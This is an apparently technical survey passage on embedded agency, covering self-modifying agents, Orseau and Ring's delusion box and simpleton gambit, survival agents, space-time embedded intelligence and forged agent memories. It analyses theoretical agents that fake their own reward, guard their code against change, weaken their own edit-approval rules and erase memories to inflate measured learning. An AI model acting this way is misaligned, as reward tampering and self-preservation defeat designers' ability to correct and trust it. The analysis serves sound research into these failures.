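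Tětek and colleagues show that this can happen in a simple world where working gives a utility of 1 and idling gives 0. Each policy names a successor, and after a certain number of steps the successors idle forever. With the numbers above, the agent works perfectly for 66 steps before this happens. The loss measured from step 1 is just under 0.01, so the plan counts as nearly optimal. The loss is about 0.1 when measured from step 23, about 1 from step 45, and 10 from step 67, which is everything the agent could have had.

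Making the agent more patient postpones the collapse but does not prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent could work for about 11,500 steps before it stopped.

The limit also holds only on average, so an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. Suppose one possible first percept has a probability of 0.001. The agent could adopt a policy that idles forever after that percept and works after any other. The average loss would be 0.009, which is within the permitted error, but one agent in a thousand would idle from its second step onward.

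A fixed policy could also work for 66 steps and then stop, with the same small loss at the start. Self-modification does worse in the comparison because an agent unable to modify itself is assumed to stay within $\epsilon$ of the best choice at every step, while one that can modify itself may hand its next choice to a policy with no such guarantee. Tětek and colleagues also stress that they analyse the worst case and not every such agent would deteriorate so badly.

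In a 2021 presentation of the work, Tětek and colleagues called exponential discounting "the culprit". Their formula supports this, because if $\gamma$ were 1 and the agent had a fixed lifetime, the expected loss could never exceed $\epsilon$. In the paper, they recommend studying that case, since designers may care what the agent does in the long run and discount only because planning far ahead is too difficult.

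Their model is also dualistic. The agent modifies itself through special actions that have no other effect on the world. They add that it may not be possible to define self-modification for an embedded agent, because no clear boundary separates the agent from its environment.

### What this means for a learner that has to run

Together, the two papers give no guarantee that a computable learner will keep its goal. Theorem 16 applies only to an agent that always finds the best action, and no program can do this for a universal agent. The limit computable version of AIXI is closer to something people could build, but it loses the guarantee because it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and that shortfall can grow.

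A computable learner also has more reason to modify itself. The agent in Theorem 16 already behaves optimally, so it loses nothing by refusing every risky modification, but a real machine might gain a lot from a faster planner. Suppose it expects a value of 6 if it leaves itself unchanged, 7 if an edit works and 1 if the edit goes wrong, and gives the edit a 90 per cent chance of working. The edit has an expected value of 6.4, so a realistic agent makes it despite a 10 per cent chance of ruining itself.

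An obvious precaution is to accept an edit only when the estimated gain exceeds any plausible error in the estimate. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses such a rule for programs that learn to classify examples and can change how they learn. A program must prove that an edit will increase its utility on the evidence it has before it makes the edit.

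Even with a proof, the edit may be harmful. Suppose a program separates two classes with a polynomial curve and raises its degree whenever this improves the fit. With ten training examples, a polynomial of degree nine can fit any set of labels, even labels chosen by coin toss. The program would then classify every training example correctly but be right only half the time on new examples.

Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of formulas can label in every possible way. They prove that a program is guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the data's source, if and only if the family of all formulas it could ever reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension. They also prove that a program may edit itself past this limit, but that proof assumes a utility function that rewards flexibility for its own sake.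 Without such a reward, a program might still pass the limit, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Their safeguard allows an edit only if the edited program stays within a family of limited flexibility that its designers fixed in advance, and its measured error on separate test data falls by at least $2\epsilon_V+\tau$. Here $\epsilon_V$ is the largest likely error in the measurement and $\tau$ is the real improvement required. If measurements are accurate to within 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1 point, the measured error has to fall by 5 points, and the true error then falls by at least 1. A program that starts with an error of 30 per cent, in a family whose best member has an error of 10 per cent, can therefore make at most 20 such edits. Unlike the agent that idles after step 66, it cannot get gradually worse through a series of small mistakes.

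The data in this result come from a fixed source that does not react to the learner. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies AI agents that generate their own modifications from past failures. Its main setting makes a similar assumption, that users bring the same mix of tasks whichever version of the agent they get. Separate analyses in the paper cover tasks that respond to the agent. Neither basic guarantee covers an agent whose edits change what people ask of it or what it observes.

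The safeguard also has to stay in place when the program can edit its own rule for approving edits. The program may find that a weaker rule gives it more utility on the evidence it has, just as a realistic agent would delete a rule that made it explore. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, having something external enforce it, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit on flexibility. The first two suggestions would again put part of the agent outside the world it can change, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

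## Moving the agent's code and computation into the environment

Theorem 16 assumes that the world does not respond to the agent's code. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped that assumption in stages. In two 2011 papers, which shared a theory prize according to AGI-11's *Prizes* page, the environment can first read the agent's code and then rewrite it, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs the code. In 2012, they had the environment run the code as well.

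### The simpleton gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code, but only the agent can change it. The environment can therefore give the agent a higher payoff for installing a particular program. The simpleton gambit is the extreme case, in which the agent gets a very high payoff for turning itself into a trivial program.

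The paper, published in the proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (eds. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), presents the gambit as a story. A famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal, whichever you choose, but leave you "as intelligent as a stone". There is also a small chance that the operation will go wrong.

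A realistic chess agent refuses to set its utility function to 1 because the results would be bad according to its current utility function. The scientist's payoff would be good according to that function, so LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximizer would accept a genuine offer, since no other action would score as highly.

The utility functions of the four universal agents determine how the agents would respond. Each function scores the history regardless of which program is running, so each agent has some offer it would accept.

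| Agent | An offer it would accept |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | The observations that meet its goal, sooner than it could get them itself |
| Prediction-seeking | The same observation at every step |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out more hypotheses than its own experiments would |

The last row may be surprising, since a stone knows nothing, but it follows from the knowledge-seeking agent's utility, $-\rho(h)$. This utility depends on how many hypotheses the history rules out, not on whether the current program can understand the history. If the scientist promised to send the stone the results of a century of experiments, and the agent could not learn as much by itself, it would take the offer, even though nothing would be left to use the knowledge.

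Accepting the gambit by mistake is serious because the agent cannot then change its mind. Suppose a reward-seeking agent plans over 100 steps and would earn 0.9 per step if it refused. Accepting brings 1 per step if the offer is genuine and nothing if it is false, so the agent should accept only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. The threshold for the delusion box was only about 8 per cent, because a failed attempt wasted just one step.

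### Code that the environment can rewrite

The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box puts the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and write it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an action in the inner environment, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation $o''$, which has passed through the box, and the code $c$ that will run next. This code may differ from the code the agent proposed.

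The agent values an action $a$ after the history $h$ as

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',\,c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',\,c(h'))\,\big],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here $w$ is the horizon function, which sets how much each future score counts, and $c(h')$ is the action that the returned code would choose next. AIXI's equation has a maximum in place of $c(h')$. This agent, like a realistic one, allows for the possibility that different code will choose its later actions.

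The agent's code is part of what the environment returns, so every hypothesis also predicts what will happen to that code. The agent still has to learn which hypothesis is right, but unlike AIXI, it can represent a change in its own policy.

Much of the agent remains protected. Hibbard points out that in Orseau and Ring's first paper the agent changes its program but runs on unalterable hardware, and the same is true here. The environment can replace the code between steps, but it cannot slow down or interrupt a calculation. The history $h$ is always accurate. The agent also receives a correct copy of its current code at every step, because the delusion box filters only the observation. A real machine would have to inspect its code with a sensor or program, and either could be wrong.

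### Agents that seek only to survive

Once the environment can rewrite the code, an agent can in effect die. To study this, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It would refuse the simpleton gambit, even in the version that offers immortality, because an agent made as simple as a stone would no longer have its original code. It would also count an improvement or a bug fix as death.

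A survival agent has some reason to explore, because understanding its environment better helps it avoid danger. According to Statement 5, it will still stop exploring in some environments.

The supporting example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it, which works as a punishment. After trying action 0 a certain number of times, the agent will never choose it again. If the environment then changed so that action 0 did something useful, the agent would not find out.

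Suppose the agent plans over 100 steps and suspects that action 0 leads to a shelter that would let it survive 50 extra steps. If there is no shelter, the agent loses one step by trying the action. The attempt is worthwhile only if the agent gives the shelter a probability of more than about 2 per cent. Each deletion is evidence against the shelter, so the probability eventually falls below that level.

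Ring and Orseau take the proof technique from an earlier result about AIXI, which can also stop exploring too soon. Their example shows only that a bad environment exists, not how often a survival agent would give up in more ordinary ones.

They also expect the survival agent to avoid the delusion box, because the box provides no information about threats to the agent's code. The exception is an environment that rewrites any agent that doesn't use the box.

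### When seeking reward amounts to survival

According to Statement 6, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. Optimal here means that the agent already knows its true environment. The statement has two further conditions:

- **Only two programs are possible.** The agent runs either its original code or a simpleton program. The simpleton always takes the same action, always proposes itself as the next program, and sets the delusion box to print 0.
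- **The agent can fake its reward without going blind.** The observation has enough room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, alongside the false one.

While the agent keeps its original code, it sets the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. If the environment turns the agent into the simpleton, the box gives a reward of 0. The agent's total reward over 100 steps is therefore the number of steps for which it keeps its code, which is also the survival agent's score. The agent no longer has an interest in the task its designers set, but it has a reason to watch the real world for threats.

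Ring and Orseau think the result applies more generally, and that real reward-seeking agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also consider it reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn about its environment will end up doing the same, but they do not prove this.

This result depends mostly on the first condition. If the simpleton left the box printing a reward of 1, the agent would earn just as much after losing its code and would have no reason to protect it. An agent that had not yet gained control of its reward would welcome the change, which would amount to a simpleton gambit. The two 2011 papers thus describe the same agent, which keeps or gives up its code depending on what happens to the reward afterwards. An agent that had permanently fixed its reward at the maximum might care much less about being erased than one that had to renew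 the deception at every step.

The range of the rewards matters for the same reason. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the simpleton's constant 0 would be the best possible reward. Martin and colleagues found a similar effect in AIXI.

Statement 6 also does not cover upgrades, because it allows only the original code and the simpleton. Given the choice, a reward-seeking agent would install a program that was better at defending the false reward, but a survival agent would not.

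### Agents that must blind themselves

Ring and Orseau give the prediction-seeking agent a different simpleton, one that lets the real observations through. With the first simpleton, the box would always print 0, which is perfectly predictable, so the agent would lose nothing by turning into it. In a complicated world, the real observations would cause prediction errors for a long time, so the optimal agent has to protect its code, much as a survival agent does.

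The learning version faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It has to replace its observations with ones it can predict, so it cannot see threats coming, but if it looks at the world to protect itself, it will make prediction errors. They suspect it would still find the box very appealing.

Ring and Orseau are less certain about what the goal-seeking agent would do. It may first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and use the box there. It may instead pursue its goal in the real world, unless that is more dangerous than using the box. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, so spending four steps to find shelter is worthwhile only if it makes success at least 16 times more likely. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of surviving long enough to use the box would therefore use it immediately, since even certain success after four steps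 would be only ten times more likely.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is different

Ring and Orseau's Statement 7 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. The agent still has to stop the environment from rewriting its code, because it can't choose informative experiments once that code has been replaced. They say that the threat of death makes the agent "somewhat more timorous", but they do not work out how much curiosity it would give up for safety.

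Their argument uses a simpler, surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. They assume that the agent would see only predictable zeros after its code was rewritten, so it needs its original code to be surprised. But keeping the code does not guarantee surprise. If the agent spent 100 steps in a sealed room where nothing happened, it would score 0, while a survival agent would score 100. The surprise-seeking agent therefore has a reason to leave the room.

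The argument is less convincing if the room contains a source of noise. Suppose a machine in the room displays one of 256 equally likely symbols at each step. The agent would mispredict about 99.6 per cent of them, so it would score almost as much as a survival agent as long as it kept its code. It would have little reason to do anything except guard itself and the machine. Ring and Orseau's hypotheses are deterministic, but a long enough sequence that the agent could not predict would have the same effect.

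KL-KSA would still choose to leave, because it does not count noise as information. Statement 7's conclusion therefore seems more likely to hold for KL-KSA than for the 2011 agent, although nobody had defined KL-KSA when Ring and Orseau made the argument.

### From rewritable code to an agent the world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* starts with two older definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg's measure scores an agent by its average reward across all suitable computable environments, giving more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score, but no machine can run it. Under Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, the ideal agent is the best program that a particular computer can run. For example, the computer might allow the program 0.01 seconds per step and take a default action if the program has not finished.

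Orseau and Ring combine the two and let the program choose its successor. No program can always find the agent that is best by this definition, but that agent is itself a program the computer can run. It still has private memory and a processor that the environment cannot affect.

The next version is the space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are both in the environment. Orseau and Ring temporarily drop the limits on time and memory, and an outside machine runs the code instantly. At step $t$, the current program $\pi_t$ produces a candidate successor, $\pi'_t$. The environment then determines $\pi_{t+1}$, the actual contents of the agent's memory at the next step.

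Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary. If the agent wants to move its arm, it can write the command into the shared memory, where the environment can read it. The environment can write a camera image there in return. The value of a program after a history $h$ of earlier memory contents is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h')\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(h'\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\,\big],\qquad h'=h\pi_t\pi'_t$$

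The first sum runs over what the agent might write, and the second over what the environment might do with it. The factor $\gamma_t$ sets how much each step counts. For example, if the agent writes an improved version of itself, the environment might keep it with probability 0.9 and corrupt it with probability 0.1. The agent's value is the average of the values of these two futures, weighted by their probabilities.

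Such an agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI, AIXI*tl* and the Gödel machine cannot make such predictions. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

When the environment can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises that agent, gives it a reward of 0 forever, and gives every other agent a reward of 1. How good an agent is then depends on how likely the designers consider such environments to be.

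The last change concerns the term $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, the probability that the agent's program writes a particular successor. Up to now, the outside machine has done that computation. Orseau and Ring replace the term with a probability given by the environment, because the environment now runs the program. Both sums then describe things the environment does, so they can merge into one:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

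Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of memory contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes step $t$. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The equation needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) restates the equation as choosing the initial program with the highest expected total of discounted utility. This means designers must decide which bits to put in a block of real-world memory at the start, after which the laws of physics determine what happens.

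### A heart in a grid of cells

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid is on or off, and a fixed rule updates it according to its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. If $\tilde l$ is 10,000 bits, the square measures 100 by 100, and the designers can choose among $2^{10{,}000}$ starting patterns. The cells around the square may be in any state.

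One part of the square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

Suppose a glider heads towards the heart in half of the possible surroundings. An unprotected heart lasts 1,000 steps if no glider comes and 20 if one does, for an average of 510. A design that uses most of its cells for a shield is better, because it lasts 700 steps either way. With enough cells, the best design might detect gliders and learn where they come from.

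The best design might also be very simple. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing hits it. If the heart were such a block and the designers were certain its surroundings were empty, no design could do better than the block alone. The equation's solution has to be intelligent only if intelligence is useful under the designers' beliefs about the world.

The 2011 survival agent had to keep all of its code unchanged. Here everything except the heart can change, and the heart may move from the cells where it began. The utility function could even count the live cells in the whole grid, without regard to the original square.

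### What disappears and what stays outside

The space-time equation has one maximum at the beginning and only sums after that, whereas AIXI's equation alternates between maxima and sums. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice. Everything the agent later "decides" is a result of the environment's computation. The programmers are also part of the environment, so even their choice results from its initial conditions.

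The boundary between the agent and its world may also disappear. The first program, $\pi_1$, occupies a definite block of memory, but its parts can spread, mix with their surroundings or copy themselves elsewhere. Orseau and Ring say that later values of $\pi_t$ may be only a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores, and this window can cover the entire environment. It is then unclear what it would mean for the agent to die, since there may be no fact about which cells are the agent.

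The utility function, the discount factors and the prior $\rho$ stay outside the environment, so nothing in it can edit them. The best initial program may not represent them. For example, the cells that shield the heart need no description of the heart's value. A result like Theorem 16 therefore applies only if the program contains a utility function.

An ideal designer also stays outside the environment and can compare every possible program without using any of the environment's time or energy. In AIXI, the agent had this unlimited computing power. Orseau and Ring give it to the designer instead, but real programmers do not have it either. Orseau and Ring recognise that people know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe they live in, to solve the equation.

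### Choosing a successor from the inside

Orseau and Ring's designer avoids the problem of self-reference by using an equation to score each program from outside and choosing the best, whether or not that program can reason about itself.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving AI faces the same choice its designers did, because it has to decide what its next version should be. But it has to choose from inside the world, which makes self-reference a problem again.

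In this model, the agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. An action includes the code the agent will run next, so the same rule covers moving an arm and installing a successor. The model also includes some probability that the boundary between the agent and the environment breaks down, but it represents everything that might follow with a single number.

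Suppose the component suggests a successor that works in the same way. The agent has to prove that the successor will choose well. It could do so by showing that the successor will act only on proofs and that whatever the successor proves will be true. But if both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can't prove the second claim unless the system is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. If the agent uses ordinary set theory, without assuming that its successor's proofs are true, it presses the button, but then it can't justify even harmless changes to its code.

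One partial solution is a series of formal systems in which each can prove that whatever the one below it proves is true. An agent that starts at the seventh level can rewrite itself only seven times. Another solution permits unlimited rewrites, but each system can prove this about the next only for certain kinds of statement, such as the statement that at every future step the AI will not have destroyed the world. These results concern agents that reason by formal proof, but Fallenstein and Soares report that an approach based on probabilities ran into almost the same button problem.

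### Knowledge-seeking in the second framework

Orseau and Ring's 2012 paper does not discuss any of the 2011 claims about knowledge-seeking. Its only worked examples of utility are the heart and the number of live cells. Statement 4 cannot carry over unchanged, because it concerns a filter between the world and the agent's observations, and the new framework has no fixed place for a filter. Statement 7 compares a knowledge-seeking agent with one that preserves its original code, but in the new framework an agent's code and the data it collects share the same changing memory.

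One could try to define a knowledge-seeking utility that rewards improbable memory contents, $u(\pi_{1:t})=-\rho(\pi_{1:t})$. The best initial program might then expose its memory to random electrical noise, which is a new form of the 2011 agent's weakness.

A better utility would measure information gain, which is how much the memory's contents revealed about which hypothesis was true. A program could not raise its score by writing invented data, because the ideal designer could work out in advance what it would write and would learn nothing from it. But this protection would depend on the designer's beliefs, which are still outside the environment. The utility would also give the same score to a scientist and a simple recording device that stored the same data, just as the 2011 agent would give up its mind for a century of experiments.

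### Is the framework too general?

Critics of the framework worry that it loses the essence of an agent, which is to receive inputs and produce outputs. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau replied that an interface doesn't guarantee agency either, since a stone can be described as something that ignores its inputs and always produces the same output. He added that an AI might copy itself and spread across many computers and robots, and asked how anyone could then identify it as a single entity. He answered the complaint that the framework is hard to use with "blame the real world". He thought it probably had little relevance to applied machine learning but was important for understanding artificial general intelligence.

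Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to include every problem of being embedded. But they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

In his reply, Orseau defends the framework as a description of the world but doesn't answer this objection. The equation defines the best program as the one with the best expected results, and everything specific has to come from $u$ and $\rho$. To find out whether a reward-seeking program would tamper with its reward, one would first have to specify which physical events count as reward, which parts of the environment carry it, and what the program could do to them. Ring and Orseau could argue for Statements 5 to 7 in 2011 because they had specified such details, including the program that would replace the agent.

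Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change less of the original model. Their joint AIXI keeps actions and percepts separate but treats both as the output of a single process that the agent has to learn about.

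## Can an agent trust a memory the world can rewrite?

A middle course between AIXI and the space-time framework is to move only one part of the agent into its environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion to the space-time paper, Orseau and Ring do this with the agent's memory. The environment can change the agent's record of its past actions and observations, but not its code, and the agent still has unlimited computing power. They ask whether such an agent could ever find out that someone had replaced its memories with plausible false ones.

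Unreliable memory is most serious for knowledge-seeking agents. They resist the delusion box because they gain nothing from an observation they can already predict, but an agent with an unreliable memory may not know what it has already seen.

### Two ways to check a record

In this model, the environment returns the agent's whole memory at each step instead of a single observation. The environment is honest if it returns the previous memory with the latest action and observation added at the end. A record is true if the environment has been honest at every step, and counterfeit otherwise. The agents plan as if everything in their memory happened.

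A deterministic agent can check its memory for tampering. It always makes the same choice after the same history, so it can run its policy on the recorded observations and see whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If the record shows a left turn where the policy turns right, the record is counterfeit. By Theorem 1, an agent can prove some records counterfeit with this test.

Theorem 2 shows that an agent's remembered actions can match its policy even after the environment has rewritten its memory. Suppose the environment leaves the memory intact for ten steps, then deletes the last five entries and changes the last remaining observation. The agent chose all the remaining actions before that observation, so they still match its policy. If the environment repeats this every ten steps, then after 1,000 steps the agent will remember only about 500 of them, and its memory will have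 been altered about 100 times. The environment also receives the agent's responses to two different observations at the same point, although the agent remembers only one.

An agent with a reliable watch could detect this trick by comparing the number of steps that had actually passed with the number of entries in its memory. Orseau and Ring call a record of the right length "watch consistent".

An environment that must pass both the action test and the length test cannot rewind the agent to see what it would have done. At each step, the agent reveals only the action that follows from its current record. To switch to a different record of the right length, the environment must therefore predict at least one action that the agent never revealed.

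### Which universal agents an environment can fool

According to Statement 1 of the paper, some environment can alter the prediction-seeking agent's memory infinitely often and still pass both tests. The argument uses two simple worlds, one that always shows 0 and one that always shows 1. In either world, the agent soon predicts every observation correctly, and its behaviour settles into a pattern that a program can compute. The deceptive environment behaves like the all-0 world until this has happened. It then switches the agent's memory at every step between the record it would have from the all-0 world and the record from the all-1 world.

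No program can run a universal agent's policy in general, but the deceptive environment only has to reproduce how the agent would behave in two very simple worlds. A finite table can list the agent's actions before its behavior settles, and a short program can supply the rest. The argument shows that such a table exists, but not that anyone could work it out.

Statement 2 extends the result to the reward-seeking agent, which stops exploring in some worlds and settles into a computable routine. Designers could make it explore more, but it would still have to spend a growing share of its time collecting reward. If the environment could predict those times, it could forge records then. Encrypting the memory is not a general solution either, because the agent would need to be able to write to its memory, which it can't do in the all-0 world. Orseau told MIRI in an interview that "security by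 obfuscation can only delay memory hackers".

According to Statement 3, no environment can fool the knowledge-seeking agent more than a finite number of times. Suppose a program could predict all the agent's actions from some step onward. Another program could then describe a world identical to the real one as long as the agent acted as predicted, but with different observations once it did anything else. The agent would never find out which of the two worlds it was in, even though a single unpredicted action would reveal it.

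An agent that passed up such an easy experiment forever would not be exploring well. But Orseau had already proved that the knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores its world as well as possible, so no program can predict it in this way. The paper describes the two worlds as differing at a single step, but the argument works only if the difference persists, because an agent can miss one chance to learn and still explore well in the long run. The same reasoning seems to apply to KL-KSA, which, as Orseau and colleagues proved, learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

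These three claims, like those about the delusion box, lack full proofs, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in the third. An environment might be able to turn a true record into a false one by a mechanical rule, without predicting the agent from scratch. Swapping every 0 and 1 would fail, because the agent's first action is always the same, but Orseau and Ring do not exclude other rules, such as changing a detail that makes no difference to what the agent does next.

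Under Statement 3, the environment can also fool the agent only a finite number of times, but that number has no upper bound, and a single forgery could replace the agent's entire past.

### Forging the memory of an agent that can run

In Statement 3, the knowledge-seeking agent is protected only because no program can predict its actions. No computable deterministic agent has this protection, whatever its goal. Orseau and Ring do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions.

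Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. The environment contains a copy of $\pi$ and uses it to write two false records. One has an endless run of 0s for its observations, and the other has an endless run of 1s:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}\,\pi(A_{t-1})\,0,\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}\,\pi(B_{t-1})\,1$$

Both records start empty. At each step, the environment adds to each record the action the agent would take next, followed by the invented observation. It then puts $A_t$ in the agent's memory after odd-numbered steps and $B_t$ after even-numbered ones. The agent therefore remembers seeing three 0s after step 3 and four 1s after step 4.

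Both records pass the action test, because $\pi$ produced every action in them. They also pass the length test, because each has $t$ entries after $t$ steps. But $A_t$ is never the beginning of $B_{t+1}$, so the environment alters the agent's memory at every step after the first, and it can do so regardless of what the agent does.

Leike and Hutter use a similar device to prove that no program can compute the universal prior. If one could, a world could run that program and always print the symbol to which the prior assigned the lower probability. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) mention a related limit on reward-seeking agents, that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world.

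Limit-computable agents are a less obvious case, because their programs never signal a final answer that the environment could copy. But a real machine must eventually act on its current answer. The environment can run the same program for the same length of time and get the same answer.

The forgery requires a copy of the agent's program and enough computing power to run it twice per step. An accident is very unlikely to meet these conditions, but an attacker with a stolen copy of the software and a bigger computer could. Designers could make the agent's choices depend on a secret 128-bit key, which an attacker would have to find among about $3\times10^{38}$ possibilities. The key would have to be stored where the environment could not read it, so part of the agent would again lie outside its world.

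### A world where random choices do better

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that has no clock and knows only what is in its memory. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives it a reward of 0 and sets its memory to the same state. The environment also records the agent's action at step 2. From step 3 onward, repeating that action brings a reward of 0 and the same memory again, while any other action brings a reward of 1.

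At step 3, a deterministic agent has the same memory it had at step 2, so it takes the same action and gets 0. The same thing happens at every later step, however intelligent the agent is, because it never remembers that the action failed.

An agent that picks its actions at random does better. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, but this is correct only when there are two. The random agent gets a reward whenever it avoids one particular action, so its average is $1-1/|A|$. With four actions, for example, the average is 0.75, not 0.25. The theorem still holds, since every deterministic agent gets 0.

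In the ordinary model, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so AIXI never needs to act randomly. Orseau and Ring compare their result to game theory, where a player may need to choose at random in a game played only once. They suggest that random behaviour may be necessary in "certain universes (perhaps our own)".

This example depends on the agent not knowing the time. With a reliable watch, a deterministic agent could take its actions in turn and would do as well as the random agent in this world.

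Random behaviour also weakens the action test. An agent that chooses every action by tossing a coin might have taken any series of actions, so it can never prove that a record is false. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history. They also ask what would happen if the environment could change the agent's code as well. The agent could not then infer its past actions from its present policy, because it might have been running different code.

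### Planning without a reliable past

So far, the agents have trusted their memories. Orseau and Ring also try to define one that knows its memory may be false and doesn't know how many steps have passed. Before it can plan, it has to work out which worlds would have left it with the memory it has now. They first consider an agent that only observes, and give a memory $m$ the probability

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t=m}\gamma_t$$

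Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of world $q$, and the inner sum runs over the steps at which that world puts $m$ in the agent's memory. The factor $\gamma_t$ gives later steps less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of these factors over all steps. A discount like this is needed because the agent might be at any of infinitely many steps, and equal weights would add up to infinity.

Suppose two worlds have the same prior weight. Step 1 has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. One world always gives the agent the memory $m$. The other gives it $m$ only at step 3, which has a weight of 1/8. An agent that finds $m$ in its memory should therefore favour the first world by 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

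Including actions leads to an infinite regress. The agent has to predict what it will do after its next action. But its future self won't know what came before, so it will have to consider every past that could have led to its memory. Each of those pasts depends on what the agent would have done in it.

Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all sequences of past actions as equally likely. This makes the calculation possible, but it discards useful evidence, namely the agent's knowledge of its own policy. The action test depends on that knowledge. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

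### Learning the same thing twice

Orseau argues that an agent cannot fake knowledge because it already knows whatever it would insert. But an agent that can erase its memory can make itself ignorant again. The following example is an inference from the definitions of information gain, not a published result about knowledge-seeking agents.

Suppose an agent considers eight worlds equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and three yes-or-no experiments, each of which rules out half of the remaining worlds, would reveal which one is real. If information gain is the fall in entropy at each step, the gains over 20 steps add up to

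$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(\mathrm{Ent}_{t-1}-\mathrm{Ent}_t\right)=\mathrm{Ent}_0-\mathrm{Ent}_{20}\le 3$$

All the terms in between cancel, and the final entropy cannot be less than 0, so the agent can never gain more information than the 3 bits of uncertainty it started with.

The limit also holds on average when the agent measures gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) proves that the expected gains from successive steps add up to the expected gain from the whole series. In a single run, the step-by-step gains can add up to much more than the overall change in belief, because some steps only move the agent's beliefs back towards where they started.

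Some agents have no limit on the total information they can expect to gain. Sun and colleagues note that if a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the total expected gain from tossing it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The universal prior raises a similar problem, so Cohen and colleagues use a slightly steeper version with finite entropy. Their proof that their agent, Inq, eventually performs optimally requires the amount to learn to be finite.

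Now suppose the agent performs one experiment, erases the result at the next step, and keeps repeating these two steps. In 20 steps it makes the same one-bit discovery ten times. If it adds up the gain it calculates at each discovery and ignores the erasures, it will record 10 bits, more than three times the amount there was to learn.

The proof by Sun and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires the agent's average future belief to equal its present belief. Ordinary evidence satisfies this condition. An agent that gives two possibilities equal probability may expect to become certain of one or the other, but on average its probability for each stays at 50 per cent. Erasing a known answer violates the condition, because it takes the agent from 100 per cent back to 50 per cent with no new evidence.

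Whether the agent would choose to erase its memory depends on how it scores the future:

| How the agent scores its gains | Learn and erase for 20 steps | Perform all three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| By its beliefs at each later step, ignoring erasures | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| By its beliefs at each later step, counting erasures as losses | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| By its beliefs when it makes the plan | 1 bit | 3 bits |

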